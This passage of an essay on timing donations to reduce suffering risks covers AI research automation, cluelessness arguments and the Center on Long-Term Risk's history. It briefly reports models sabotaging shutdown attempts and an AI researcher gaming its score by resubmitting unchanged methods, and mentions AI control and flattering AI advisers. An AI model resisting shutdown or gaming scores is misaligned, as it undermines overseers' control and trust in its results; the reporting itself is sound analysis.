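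The programme has three steps. Researchers first argue that a property would make suffering more likely and distinguish it from similar but harmless ones. For instance, they separate excessive punishment from ordinary enforcement of norms. They then design tests for the property. Finally, they vary the training or instructions of research models to see what makes it appear or disappear. In one experiment, Maxime Riché trained models to behave spitefully in simple games based on the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other, and checked whether the spite spread to other settings.

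Spite and vengefulness are human concepts that fit AI systems loosely, so tests of this kind face the problems that Gupta and colleagues describe. They cite an earlier experiment in which models sabotaged attempts to shut them down. Later work traced much of this apparent self-preservation to ambiguous instructions and rewards for finishing the task. Taylor proposes safeguards such as comparing several tests of the same property, changing the wording slightly and searching for cases where a test gives the wrong answer.

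None of these safeguards shows that a test will predict how a far more powerful system behaves in a real conflict. Researchers cannot stage such a conflict realistically, and may never be able to. They can only check whether a test predicts behaviour across the situations they can create. In the earlier example, *q* may be high for questions about today's models and low for questions about the systems that matter most.

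Taylor acknowledges this and puts more weight on research as training for researchers, which she is more optimistic about than the results. She thinks it pretty likely that new considerations or opportunities will require a major change of direction within a few years, so she favours work that teaches people to define a property precisely and run sound experiments. This is close to what Ord calls self-improvement. This view also gives her a reason to avoid some work that would look productive, such as searching for the prompt that best suppresses spite in a current model, since that prompt may be useless for the next one.

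## Leaving research to future AI systems

If AI systems will soon do in a week the research that now takes a small team a year, a donor could stop paying the team and save the money to buy AI labour later. This plan assumes that capable systems will arrive before it is too late to influence s-risks, and that they will be good at conceptual and strategic questions, whose answers are hard to check. It also assumes that suffering reducers will be able to use these systems, and that someone will know what to ask and how to judge the replies.

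Leaving research to AI could save a lot of money. In an experiment described below, from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner paid human researchers $150 an hour. Each AI researcher cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the computers for its experiments. At those prices, 1,000 hours of research would cost $150,000 with human researchers and $4,000 with AI. If people have to spend 100 hours setting the questions and checking the answers, the AI project would cost $19,000, about an eighth as much as the human one. If they have to spend 500 hours, it would cost $79,000, just over half as much.

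Such low prices also weaken the case for building up a large fund. The $400,000 that the Center on Long-Term Risk set out to raise for 2026 would buy 100,000 hours of AI labour, or about fifty working years. If AI labour stays this cheap, a donor can postpone research without setting aside much money. A large fund would help if a surge in demand for the best systems raised prices, but AI labour would then be less of a bargain.

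### Problems that cannot wait for better AI

Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* responds to a more general version of the argument, which holds that alignment is the only thing to work on now. On this view, a misaligned superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) would take over and make all other preparation irrelevant, while people could ask an aligned one to solve their remaining problems. Forethought accepts this reasoning for some problems. For example, someone who searches for new drugs by hand today makes a difference only until AI can search much faster.

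For suffering reducers, research done now still matters if future AI turns out to be misaligned. A takeover might make plans for a good human future pointless, but a misaligned system could still cause an s-risk out of spite or by carrying out a threat. Research on preventing that can't wait for an aligned system. Aligned AI may not help either, because a system that does what its owner wants will work on preventing suffering only if the owner asks it to.

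Forethought also describes problems that arise before AI can manage them. Power-seeking people might use moderately capable AI to take over a country or an AI company, and would then control the more capable systems developed later. Other problems arise late but are easiest to influence early. For example, Forethought expects major new agreements on outer space by around 2027, and the last significant one has stayed almost unchanged for nearly 60 years. Treaties can take years to negotiate, and people need time to learn enough to make good decisions, however clever their AI advisers are.

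Some bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will win. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of the world's future power to a 20 per cent chance of having all of it, but once one of them has won, it has no reason to share. Similarly, rival powers might agree now to outlaw cruelty to digital minds, since none of them knows yet which would own most of those minds and lose the most from the ban. Forethought lists digital minds and space among the areas where opportunities may close early.

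The order in which AI gains different abilities may matter more than when each arrives. *Beyond Existential Risk* counts the deployment of AGI as a possible lock-in in itself, because people may hand over control to it. A system that could do the research on reducing suffering risks might therefore arrive only when the outcome is being settled. Companies also find it easiest to train AI on tasks with plenty of data and reliable feedback, so AI that speeds up AI development could come well before AI that reasons well about preventing conflict and cruelty.

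### What AI researchers could do in 2026

AI companies report fast progress in automating their own research. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. Some of these tasks would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's goal for March 2028 is an automated AI researcher, which Fortune (2026) describes as a system that could set its own research questions. This difference is important for s-risk research because choosing the question is a large part of the work.

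Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites a test in which AI systems try to reproduce the results of published papers from the original code and data. The systems succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and had nearly reached the test's limit fifteen months later. Other evidence from the companies is weaker. METR (2026) reviewed a staff survey that Anthropic had used in a report on the risks of automated research, and concluded that the survey provided little evidence, partly because of its sample size and how it framed its questions. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that outsiders depend almost entirely on what companies choose to release.

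Two experiments with Claude Opus 4.8 suggest the limits of AI systems' ability to do research in mid-2026. Chen and colleagues asked the model to correct ten known failures of language models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For each failure, five instances of the model worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, trained small models using methods they devised, and received a score after each attempt. In all ten cases, the top-scoring method also improved results on a test the instances had never seen. Experienced human researchers proposed ideas for seven of the failures, and the best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

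The comparison favours the AI, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The people had up to eight hours to develop an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing a score, while the AI's result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The AI also cheated in 2.4 per cent of 1,601 runs, for instance by resubmitting an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance. Chen and colleagues excluded the cases they detected.

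Without a score to improve, the same model did much worse. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave it the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days for each, and $3,000 to spend on running the model. The researchers who wrote those papers then graded the model's attempts as if reviewing them for a leading conference. They gave one attempt 2 out of 6 and the other 1, and rejected both.

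The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, but showed poor research judgement. Both gave up their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after small and unconvincing tests. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats instead of rethinking the research. Both left more than half of their model budget unspent, so more money would probably not have helped.

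Two papers are a tiny sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues saw similar failures when they repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but they have not yet tried stronger models. The agent did produce one result that they consider potentially interesting. While studying the personas that language models adopt, a topic that the Center on Long-Term Risk also studies, it found that training a model only on the style of misaligned answers did not make it broadly misaligned.

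### Tests of conceptual reasoning

Much research on s-risks is harder to grade with a fixed score than the work in either experiment. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) call a question conceptual if people can't look up the right answer and don't agree on a method for finding it, but can still make progress by debating arguments. Whether a near miss would be worse than other alignment failures is largely a conceptual question.

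One dataset is used to test models on arguments rather than conclusions, because people find it easier to agree about arguments. One example claims to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, all of her beliefs are true, and therefore Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critic objects that the first premise already contains an "ought", but that premise only reports what she believes. A better objection is that calling all her beliefs true is itself a moral claim, since some of them are about what people ought to do. Human raters gave the first objection almost no credit, but Claude Opus 4 found it convincing.

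Newer models do better. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, August 2026) combines a larger set of rated arguments with two other tests, one of whether a model's beliefs are consistent and one of decisions in which an AI system predicts its own behaviour or deals with copies of itself. The best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6 on a scale where random guessing gets 0 and the highest realistic score is about 91. Scores have risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024, and the researchers loosely expect models to start approaching the limit of the argument test in about a year.

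A top score would still not show that AI can do the research. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, explains that the argument test measures how closely a model's ratings correlate with experts' ratings. One researcher, Emery Cooper, rated nearly all the arguments, so a model could do very well mainly by sharing her judgement. The index also does not measure how well models come up with their own arguments.

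Models do much worse at choosing between research projects. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton asked models which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, was right 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for experts. The others, including Claude Opus 5, were not clearly better than chance. But the test has only 92 pairs, and before the researchers discussed the proposals, their preferences matched one another's only 53 per cent of the time.

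### Access to the best systems

Anyone with a few thousand dollars could have paid for the model use in Kirgis and colleagues' experiments, but access to future systems may be more restricted. Forethought regards it as an open question whether superintelligent advice will be widely available or limited to a few company leaders and officials. A company whose best system can speed up its own research has an obvious reason to use it privately first. A fund's buying power during the AI transition also depends on whether its wealth keeps its value.

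Access can also come with restrictions. Claude Fable 5 refused to answer some questions in the Conceptual Reasoning Index, so the researchers gave those to Claude Opus 5. Suffering reducers may have more trouble than most users, because a question about cruel threats looks much the same whether the user wants to prevent them or make them. Groups that keep such work private might also hesitate to send it to a company's servers.

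Even if capable AI systems are available, they may not get enough research done. The essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* warns about scarce data, tedious practical work, and too little time, money, computing power and staff. These problems apply at least as much to s-risk research, which is a small field. Savings could pay for computing power and staff but could not make up for lost time.

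### Judging what AI produces

A convincing but mistaken paper on s-risks could be worse than no paper, because suffering reducers might act on it. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI could produce convincing but mistaken alignment research even if it isn't trying to deceive anyone. Training on human approval teaches a system to avoid mistakes that people notice, so the remaining mistakes tend to be ones they miss. AI may also make errors that no person would make, and reviewers may not think to look for them.

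Asking many copies of the same model doesn't solve this. If 101 independent advisers are each right 70 per cent of the time, the majority is almost certain to be right. But if the advisers are copies that all make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 70 per cent of the time. Bowkis and colleagues point out that AI researchers with the same training and data may be much closer to copies than to independent advisers.

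Expertise may not protect people from bad advice. In an experiment with AI systems for business strategy, *Beyond Black Boxes* found that highly educated participants changed their beliefs more than others without producing better solutions. Business strategy is a different subject from suffering risks, but both are hard to judge before the results come in. *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* expects sufficiently advanced AI to become capable of good philosophy by default, and is more concerned with whether it will use that ability well. For example, a system that flatters its users might be able to find the flaw in a donor's plan and still praise the plan.

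### Preparing for AI labour

Some current research will lose most of its value once AI can do the same work. One possible example is working out by hand the exact conditions under which a safe Pareto improvement stops raising demands, because researchers could check an AI's proof. Such work is still worth doing now if someone needs the answer soon, or if it trains a person who will later have to judge AI research.

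Other work makes later AI labour more useful. Forethought suggests collecting good data, writing well-defined questions, and building scaffolds (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions). It also recommends getting decision-makers used to AI advice early, since they may be slow to trust it. For s-risks, this could mean helping to set up secure access to good models for a government office that will write rules on digital minds.

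Getting useful help from AI systems a few months earlier could make a large difference. If researchers would otherwise have a year with capable systems before an outcome is settled, starting three months sooner gives them 25 per cent more time. If they would otherwise have only three months, starting three months sooner doubles their time. The real gain would probably be smaller, because the extra months come when the systems are at their weakest.

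In its *2025 Plans*, the Center on Long-Term Risk considered AI assistants for strategy research as one of three options for its main research programme. It expected AI companies to build excellent AI research engineers anyway but neglect assistants for conceptual work. It chose to concentrate on AI personas and safe Pareto improvements instead. A team from Anthropic and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research later produced the Conceptual Reasoning Index, so the area was less neglected than the Center had expected. The team was small, though, and included Caspar Oesterheld, who has also worked on surrogate goals.

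Some of this preparation may be unnecessary. Cooper and colleagues (2025) found that models' scores on conceptual arguments closely followed their general abilities, which suggests that much of the improvement will come without help from suffering reducers. Scaffolds built for today's models may also be useless in two years. Clear questions and people who can recognise a bad answer should stay useful for longer.

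Suffering reducers can probably add most on subjects that few others study, such as spite and cruel threats. Creating a set of rated arguments on those subjects would take time and require people who know them well. In the earlier dataset, rating even a short argument took 5 to 15 minutes. For the newer one, four to six people independently rated each of about 50 arguments, then spent seven to eight hours discussing them.

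## Does deep uncertainty about consequences favour waiting?

Handing research to AI systems is one way of leaving hard decisions to someone better informed. Tomasik (2013) recommended a broader version of this approach in *Charity Cost-Effectiveness in an Uncertain World*, long before AI could do any of the research. The paper starts with seat belts, which prevent injuries, but the people they save go on to eat over a thousand chickens each. Safer driving also means more car parks, which cover land where wild animals would have lived short and painful lives. But more driving warms the climate, which may destabilise politics and harm the far future. Each consideration reverses the conclusion, so anyone who stops and assumes the remaining effects cancel out gets an answer that depends on where they stopped.

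He advises favouring work that seems useful in many different futures, such as promoting cooperation, philosophical reflection and institutions that help people compromise, and calls this "punting to the future". Socrates, for example, could encourage people to think even though he could not have worked out whether the Higgs boson exists. An altruist in 1800 would almost certainly have picked the wrong specific cause, but might have guessed that world peace and wisdom would matter.

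This is a patient strategy, though most of these activities need money and staff now. Tomasik adds that concrete projects can make people wiser. For example, research on wild animal suffering today may lead others to think more carefully before they spread wildlife to other planets.

Tomasik thinks the biggest danger is that our successors will be intelligent but won't care about what we care about. Suffering reducers should take this seriously because their values are unusual. If wiser people would still fill space with life, making people wiser might increase suffering. Tomasik still expects wisdom to help, because wiser people may sympathise more with the view that suffering is especially bad, and should be more willing to make concessions to a minority. This is plausible, but he has no direct evidence for it.

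Buhler (2025), in *A summary of Tomasik's Charity Cost-Effectiveness in an Uncertain World*, objects that an action can do well in every scenario anyone has thought of and badly in others. A new consideration could overturn the judgement that promoting wisdom is robustly good, just as it could for seat belts. DiGiovanni has a related worry about the altruist in 1800. Peace and reflection probably improved human lives over the next two centuries, but the same stable civilisation produced factory farming.

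### The argument from unawareness

Lewis (2023), in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, explains the problem of cluelessness with two charities. A donor can be confident that the Against Malaria Foundation does more good in the short run than Make-a-Wish, but donations to either also have effects far into the future. Those effects probably matter more than the ones the donor can assess, and they are unlikely to cancel out. Mogensen had already argued in *Maximal Cluelessness* that cluelessness threatens many of effective altruism's priorities. His argument combines it with the maximality rule, which permits any option unless some alternative does better under every reasonable set of probabilities.

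DiGiovanni's version is about unawareness. People can describe many possible futures only vaguely. "Misaligned AI takes over", for example, could mean a universe of paperclips or an AI that leaves humans 1 per cent of everything within reach. Other possibilities haven't occurred to anyone. *Cluelessness* (DiGiovanni, 2026) sets out the argument in three premises.

1. **Normative.** To prefer action A to action B on impartial altruistic grounds, people need to expect that an idealised version of themselves, able to add up all the consequences, would give A the higher expected value. It isn't enough that A looks good by some rule of thumb.
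2. **Conceptual.** If they understand the consequences too coarsely, they have no grounds for expecting this of either action, or for expecting a tie. The actions are then incomparable, and people shouldn't force themselves to make a best guess.
3. **Empirical.** Our understanding of the total consequences of any two actions is in fact that coarse.

It follows that nobody has an impartial altruistic justification for preferring any action to any other. In DiGiovanni's view, people can still have reasons to be honest or compassionate, and can judge consequences on a familiar scale, such as what will help a neighbour.

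The method for comparing actions comes from an earlier post, DiGiovanni's *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (2025). He lists the outcomes he can think of, adds a catch-all for everything else, divides each into more specific scenarios, and assigns a value to each scenario. Since nothing justifies choosing a single probability distribution over these scenarios, he keeps a set of them. One strategy is better than another only if its expected value is higher under every distribution in the set.

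Suppose a campaign for an early law on digital minds does 10 units of good in one scenario and 10 units of harm in another. In the discussion of option value, the good scenario in such an example had a 60 per cent chance. Here, suppose the evidence allows any probability from 20 to 80 per cent and favours no figure in that range. Waiting would certainly reveal which scenario is real, but there is only a 30 per cent chance that the campaign would still be possible by then. A donor who waits therefore gains 0.3 × 10 = 3 units on average in the good scenario and loses nothing in the bad one.

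| Chance of the good scenario | Value of spending now | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 6 | 2.4 |
| 50% | 0 | 1.5 |
| 20% | −6 | 0.6 |

Spending is better if the chance is above about 59 per cent, and waiting is better below that. The range includes chances on both sides of that figure, so neither option is better than the other. They aren't equally good either. If they were, a bonus of 1 unit for waiting would make it the better option, but at 80 per cent spending would still be ahead by 6 to 3.4. This is why DiGiovanni doesn't accept weak evidence as a tiebreaker.

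Imprecision alone doesn't lead to cluelessness. If the range were 60 to 80 per cent, spending would be better throughout it. The argument therefore depends on how wide the ranges are, and DiGiovanni has two main reasons for thinking they are very wide. One is that discovering a new objection should change people's estimate of what they haven't discovered, but nobody knows by how much. For example, campaigning for digital minds might help misaligned AIs win human sympathy and take over. Someone who has just learned of this danger should perhaps expect more like it. But the considerations that come to mind are a biased sample, since people may notice benefits first if they are eager to act, or dangers first if they fear doing harm.

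He also thinks that dividing the future into finer categories doesn't help enough. Ten yes-or-no features produce 1,024 categories, and each still covers very different worlds. This is a good reason to distrust precise figures, but it doesn't show that every pair of actions is incomparable. DiGiovanni accepts that disagreement about the empirical premise depends partly on intuitions that are hard to explain.

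### Why waiting may not escape the problem

Waiting looks safer in the table because it does some good at every probability, whereas spending may do harm. In DiGiovanni's framework, this makes waiting better than doing nothing but not better than spending. He applies the same reasoning to reflection. Someone who spends the years before a crisis looking for a robustly good action may find one, but it may not be robustly better than what they would have done without looking.

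DiGiovanni divides capacity-building according to how much it disturbs the rest of the world. High-footprint capacity-building includes building a movement, spreading values, gaining influence over AI development and trying to make civilisation wiser. The low-footprint kind includes saving money, making a few contacts among influential people with very similar priorities, and doing research but sharing it selectively.

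The case for the high-footprint kind is that the future will probably go better by one's own values if more of the powerful people and AI systems in it share them. DiGiovanni replies that "power" covers many things, including access to advanced AI, influence over governments, bargaining strength and ideas that spread easily. An increase in one may reduce another. A movement that warns about dangerous AI may attract people who want to build it, by drawing attention to how powerful AI could be. Helping the United States win a race to advanced AI might strengthen liberal values but make misalignment more likely.

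Low-footprint work avoids most of these side effects, and DiGiovanni accepts that it could help successors find or carry out better interventions. But he doesn't think this shows that it does net good. One donor's decision to save may persuade others to save money they would otherwise have spent on a time-sensitive intervention. If that intervention would have been a great success, the decision has done harm, even though nobody could have known this in advance. Research can also do harm by drawing the researcher's attention to a particular strategy, so that they later try something worse than they would have done by default.

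Crowding out makes saving harmful overall only if the expected loss exceeds the saver's gain. In the table's most optimistic case, a saver gains 2.4, but another donor who copies them gets 2.4 instead of the 6 from spending, a loss of 3.6. Saving then does net harm only if the chance of being copied is above two thirds, which is implausible for a private fund. But if the abandoned project would have been worth 600, a chance of about 0.4 per cent is enough. DiGiovanni's objection is therefore weak when the stakes are ordinary and much stronger when a missed opportunity could have prevented astronomical suffering.

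He knows that such side effects can look like nitpicks, but he thinks people dismiss them because they overweight the consequences they intend and imagine their future selves as faithful extensions of who they are now. Still, an anonymous donor with a simple savings account surely has fewer ways to cause unexpected harm than a public campaign does. It's hard to say whether this difference is large enough to narrow the ranges.

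Cluelessness may be temporary, which would be a reason to save until it ends. In the discussion under his 2026 post, DiGiovanni called it plausible that much more evidence and better models of the cosmos would make some actions comparable, though he thinks that evidence and those models would be very hard to get. A patient donor would also have to reach that point before the most important outcomes become fixed. If nobody can say how long either will take, the possibility that cluelessness will end doesn't establish that waiting is better. It does give research some purpose, which research would lose if someone proved that cluelessness could never end.

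### Preventing an early lock-in

People who favour an urgent strategy have their own way of avoiding cluelessness. If some event will soon determine the long-term future, they only have to make a good outcome of that event more likely, without predicting thousands of years of politics. DiGiovanni considers this one of the most promising approaches in theory, but thinks it lacks both outcome robustness and implementation robustness.

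DiGiovanni illustrates this with AI control, which aims to keep AI systems from doing damage even if their goals are bad. He considers futures dominated by rogue AI, benevolent humans or malevolent humans, plus a catch-all for other futures. In one calculation, AI control work cuts the chance of a rogue AI future by 2 percentage points and raises the chance of a benevolent human one by 1 point, with nearly all of the remaining point going to the catch-all. If the rogue future has a value of 0.7 and the benevolent one a value of 2, the work raises expected value by 0.0058, but if the benevolent future is worth only 0.2, the work lowers it by 0.0122.

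Even someone who knows how good each future is can get the sign of the result wrong. In another calculation, the chance of a rogue future falls by 0.2 percentage points. If all of that probability goes to benevolent humans, the result is +0.0010. If only 0.04 points go to them and the rest goes to worse futures in the catch-all category, perhaps after a war with new weapons, the result is −0.0003.

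DiGiovanni says he made these numbers up, because he claims nobody has grounds for more precise ones. They illustrate how the sign could change but are not evidence that the real ranges are so wide. Hilary Greaves and MacAskill think the ranges are much narrower. In a passage DiGiovanni quotes, they doubt that any reasonable set of probabilities includes one implying that efforts to reduce AI risk save only 0.001 lives per $100. He replies that they underestimate how badly such efforts could backfire.

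The calculation uses the values of a typical longtermist, though DiGiovanni says his conclusion doesn't depend on that. Suffering reducers could leave out some terms, such as the value of happy lives, but they would still have to compare how much suffering humans, rogue AI and perhaps alien civilisations would cause if they settled space.

### Best guesses and graded preferences

In August 2026, the EA Forum held a competition for critiques of the argument and received 76 essays. *Results* (Aldred and Tremlett, 2026) reports that the judges awarded three main prizes but withheld a further prize of up to $50,000 because no essay had significantly changed their minds. The judges were Mogensen, DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton, a former director of the Center on Long-Term Risk. One of them was judging criticism of his own work, so their reaction shouldn't count for much as an independent verdict.

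Many critics reject the advice to suspend judgement, arguing that everyone has to do something and may as well act on their best guess. In remarks that DiGiovanni quotes, Gregory Lewis argues that people make better decisions when they commit to precise estimates. He also points out that forecasters do better than chance on hard geopolitical questions, which gives some reason to trust similar reasoning about which actions do more good.

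DiGiovanni replies that being forced to choose doesn't supply an impartial reason for the choice. He also thinks success at forecasting next year's elections doesn't carry over to a civilisation spread across space, because the mechanisms involved are too different. Forecasters also find out whether they were right, whereas donors will never learn how their gifts affected total suffering. The forecasters' record therefore supports best guesses about whether a government will pass a law on digital minds much more than it supports guesses about the law's effects over millions of years.

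Elliott Thornley's winning essay accepts imprecise probabilities but argues that they still rule out some plans. Suppose a campaign with high overheads is worth 3.5 if the good scenario has an 80 per cent chance and −3.5 if it has a 20 per cent chance. Neither spending everything on the original campaign nor saving everything beats the high-overhead campaign at both ends of this range. But a coin toss between those two options is worth 4.2 and −2.7, so it beats the high-overhead campaign at both ends and everywhere in between. Thornley concludes that the donor has a justified preference despite the imprecise probabilities.

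This is a good objection to the claim that no preference is ever justified, but it doesn't settle whether to spend or wait. Thornley would have the donor choose an option that is uniquely best under at least one admissible distribution, and in the table both spending and waiting qualify. Clifton replies, in Aldred and Tremlett, that being uniquely best under one distribution is very weak support, since the same option may look terrible under another. He would rather follow other moral views than rely on it.

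In *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, Vinding, a writer on suffering-focused ethics, makes a proposal that does tend to favour waiting. He thinks a preference can be more or less justified, and that two options shouldn't become completely incomparable just because one probability distribution ranks them differently from the rest. One of his formulas divides the difference between the midpoints of the two options' value ranges by the sum of the ranges' half-widths. In the table, spending ranges from −6 to 6 and waiting from 0.6 to 2.4, which gives waiting an advantage of 1.5 ÷ 6.9, or about 0.22. He suggests that research and flexible resources might do well by this measure.

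Clifton objects that the boundaries of the ranges are hopelessly fuzzy. If the chance of the good scenario lies between 30 and 90 per cent instead of between 20 and 80, the midpoint for spending rises to 2 and the midpoint for waiting only to 1.8. Spending then comes out ahead by about 0.03, so a shift that no evidence could rule out can reverse the formula's result. A reader of the essay also doubted that such a set of probabilities contains any useful information beyond whether all its members rank the same option first. Still, if one option is far ahead and only the most extreme distributions rank it lower, Vinding's graded approach seems more sensible than treating the two as incomparable.

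### Local reasons and simple rules

People might also base decisions only on the consequences they can judge, an approach called bracketing. One prize-winning essay defends a version in which a donor should prefer an act if it is better for someone and, as far as anyone can tell, not worse for anyone else. The author argues that altruistic reasons come from particular people, so uncertainty about the total effect on everyone shouldn't override a person's clear interest. DiGiovanni liked the method but doubts that it gives much guidance. A malaria donation, for example, seems to benefit some people in the far future and harm others, so the original problem returns.

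Bracketing is also poorly suited to s-risks, because nearly all the potential victims are unborn or not yet built, and today's choices affect which of them will exist. Someone who uses bracketing to decide how to reduce suffering may end up helping farmed animals this year, which is worthwhile but a different project from reducing s-risks.

Other critics argue that people can weigh specific reasons without calculating a total. A known reason for an act would then be enough to support it until someone finds a strong enough reason against it, just as we expect the sun to rise without surveying every possible catastrophe. DiGiovanni accepts that people can have reasons for an action under cluelessness but denies that they know whether those reasons outweigh the reasons against it. The sunrise comparison gives the critics' argument little support, because physicists understand why the sun rises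 and have seen it happen every day.

Simple rules could be better justified if people assumed from the start that actions usually differ only modestly in their effects. Weak evidence of an enormous effect would then hardly change their estimates, while solid evidence of a smaller benefit still would. Statisticians use similar assumptions to keep models from fitting noise. But this assumption would also weaken suffering reducers' own case for working on s-risks, which usually relies on uncertain evidence of enormous effects.

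### Unawareness as unfinished thinking

*Unawareness as a computational constraint* (West, 2026) treats much of unawareness as a lack of time to think. Someone may know that people who give up beef eat more chicken, and that chickens provide less food per day of suffering, without connecting the two facts. When they do connect them, they change their mind without learning any new facts. West argues that people can estimate how much their views would change if they kept thinking, and stop when they expect little change.

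His bound uses *v*, the current estimate of how much better one action is than another, and *R*, the expected total of squared future changes in that estimate. If people can't predict the direction of those changes, then

chance that the sign reverses ≤ 1 ÷ (1 + *v*²/*R*).

In an example from Tomasik, a boy named Andrew dislikes the look of a blood donation drive and scores it at −1. He then learns, in turn, that blood saves lives (+3), that the people saved harm nature (−5) and individual animals (−2), that a larger human population may reduce wild animal suffering (+10), and that donating takes time (−1). His total is now +4, having changed sign three times. The five later considerations average +1, but the standard error is 2.6, so the average gives almost no indication of whether the next one will be positive or negative.

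If Andrew expects one more consideration of typical size, *R* is the average of the five squares, 27.8, and his chance of another reversal could be as high as 63 per cent. If he expects it to be a tenth of that size, the bound falls to about 2 per cent. So the bound's usefulness depends on whether big considerations tend to come first. West thinks they do, at least in the person's own judgement, because people start with what seems most important, although Andrew's largest consideration came fourth.

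West also points to Stockfish, the leading chess program, which searches for longer when the move it ranks best keeps changing. But Pedro Afonso objected in a comment that chess engines have learned from huge numbers of games and can fail badly in positions unlike those. West accepts that we should be somewhat sceptical of the estimate of *R*, and that a stable best guess can still be bad if it is based on bad information.

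His approach gives a practical rule for timing: keep thinking while the estimate keeps changing, and act once it settles. Tomasik's estimates still sometimes change sign, so by this rule he should do more research before spending heavily on any option where that could happen. But the rule doesn't account for deadlines, and an estimate might settle only after the opportunity has gone.

### Vinding's two ways round the problem

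Vinding doubts that people are completely clueless, but in an essay on reducing suffering given long-term cluelessness, he considers what would follow if they were. He imagines someone who gives 95 per cent credence to a consequentialism that counts all consequences equally, and 5 per cent to one limited to roughly those that people can realistically assess. If people are clueless, the first view offers no guidance but the second still does, so this person has reason to follow the second.

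A scope restricted in this way can still extend well beyond the present. In one of Vinding's toy models, which discounts the future while the population grows steadily, 99 per cent of the value people can influence lies within the next 700 years. In another, with faster growth from space settlement, nearly all of it lies within 10,000 years. Either model leaves room for saving and for some work on s-risks. But the results depend largely on the discount rate, and Vinding doesn't claim to know the right one.

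Vinding also offers an approach that doesn't depend on consequentialism. In *A virtue-based approach to reducing suffering given long-term cluelessness*, he imagines a general who could immediately stop his soldiers from torturing people. A compassionate person would stop them without first working out the effects on the distant future. Virtue can also include being effective, since it seems more compassionate to save 1,000 chickens from being boiled alive than to save 10.

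*Announcing Cluelessness Critiques Competition* reports that one judge wanted replies of this type to also explain why saving two drowning children is better than saving one, without reintroducing cluelessness. Vinding can say that a virtuous person cares about the children in front of them. This answer works less well for s-risks, where the victims are distant and the donor's action may help or harm them. Virtue also gives only loose guidance on timing, because compassion can be a reason to act at once and prudence a reason to save money for later.

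### What follows for timing

If all three premises are true, deep uncertainty removes the impartial case for saving as well as for spending, so it doesn't favour waiting. A donor would have to decide on other grounds, such as a promise to supporters about when the money will be used, or compassion for those who are suffering now. DiGiovanni also thinks that people who continue their work only because nobody has offered anything better should admit it, since doing so keeps them open to changing course.

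A donor who rejects the normative premise in favour of bracketing will focus more on present or near-future suffering, but need not spend everything this year. The consequences of a fund that helps more farmed animals in ten years may be nearly as easy to assess as those of spending now, so investment returns and future opportunities still matter.

If the conceptual premise alone fails, people should act on their best guesses, including guesses about strange and remote effects. The earlier comparisons between spending and waiting then apply unchanged, and uncertainty favours waiting only when option value outweighs the risk of losing the opportunity.

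The empirical premise could fail for some actions and not for others, and the case for waiting could be strongest if it does. DiGiovanni himself mentions that saving resources until the situation is clearer might be justified even if most direct work isn't. A donor who believes this should save quietly and do careful research. But some small, reversible direct work might also be justified, such as persuading an AI company to delete a rule that would block surrogate goals after a catastrophe. If so, the donor should do that work now and save their remaining resources.

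## What the changing priorities of suffering-risk organisations show

The argument from cluelessness led Jesse Clifton to step down in January 2025 after five years as director of the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR). He no longer believed that anyone could tell whether work on s-risks reduces suffering or adds to it. CLR had changed direction several times before he left and has done so again since. If research on s-risks keeps going out of date, donors may do better to wait. But researchers in a young field who are learning quickly would also change direction often, and they would have learned much less without funding.

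### From broad essays to tests of language models

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) grew out of a student group in Switzerland and was first called the Foundational Research Institute. According to its *Transparency* page, volunteers did all its work in 2013, and it spent $28,422 in 2014. Its early research was about what kinds of s-risk there might be, and Tomasik did much of the thinking. By its own account, more researchers joined from 2016, published its first journal articles and discussed possible interventions, including surrogate goals. It also ran many projects outside s-risk research but dropped them in 2019.

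That year Clifton wrote a research agenda, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, on how to prevent conflict between advanced AI systems. It drew on game theory, international relations and behavioural economics. In its plans for 2021, the Center on Long-Term Risk made this subject its first priority and hoped to build a research field around bargaining between AI systems that learn. Its second priority was malevolence, including how an AI system might develop a preference for suffering. Work on malevolent people went more slowly than planned in 2021 because a key staff member was ill for most of the year.

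By then the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) had about fourteen full-time staff in London. It depended heavily on one funder, the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a non-profit that CLR advised on grants and that had given it around $1.24 million. In its review of 2021, CLR described its finances as good but warned that it might face serious difficulties without this funder's support. CLR's net assets of about 2.1 million Swiss francs included nearly 1.5 million in grants that it had not yet received.

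A year later CLR was short of money. It cut its planned budget for 2023 by 30 per cent, and staff took voluntary pay cuts, which stretched its reserves to six months. It asked donors for at least $750,000, enough for nine months, with a main goal of $2.17 million, enough for twelve. When someone on the EA Forum asked how "hingey" a donation was, the reply was that this was a particularly good time to give to CLR compared with the past, and probably with the future. Any charity short of money has a reason to say this, but it may well have been true, since CLR expected that it might have to shrink without more donations.

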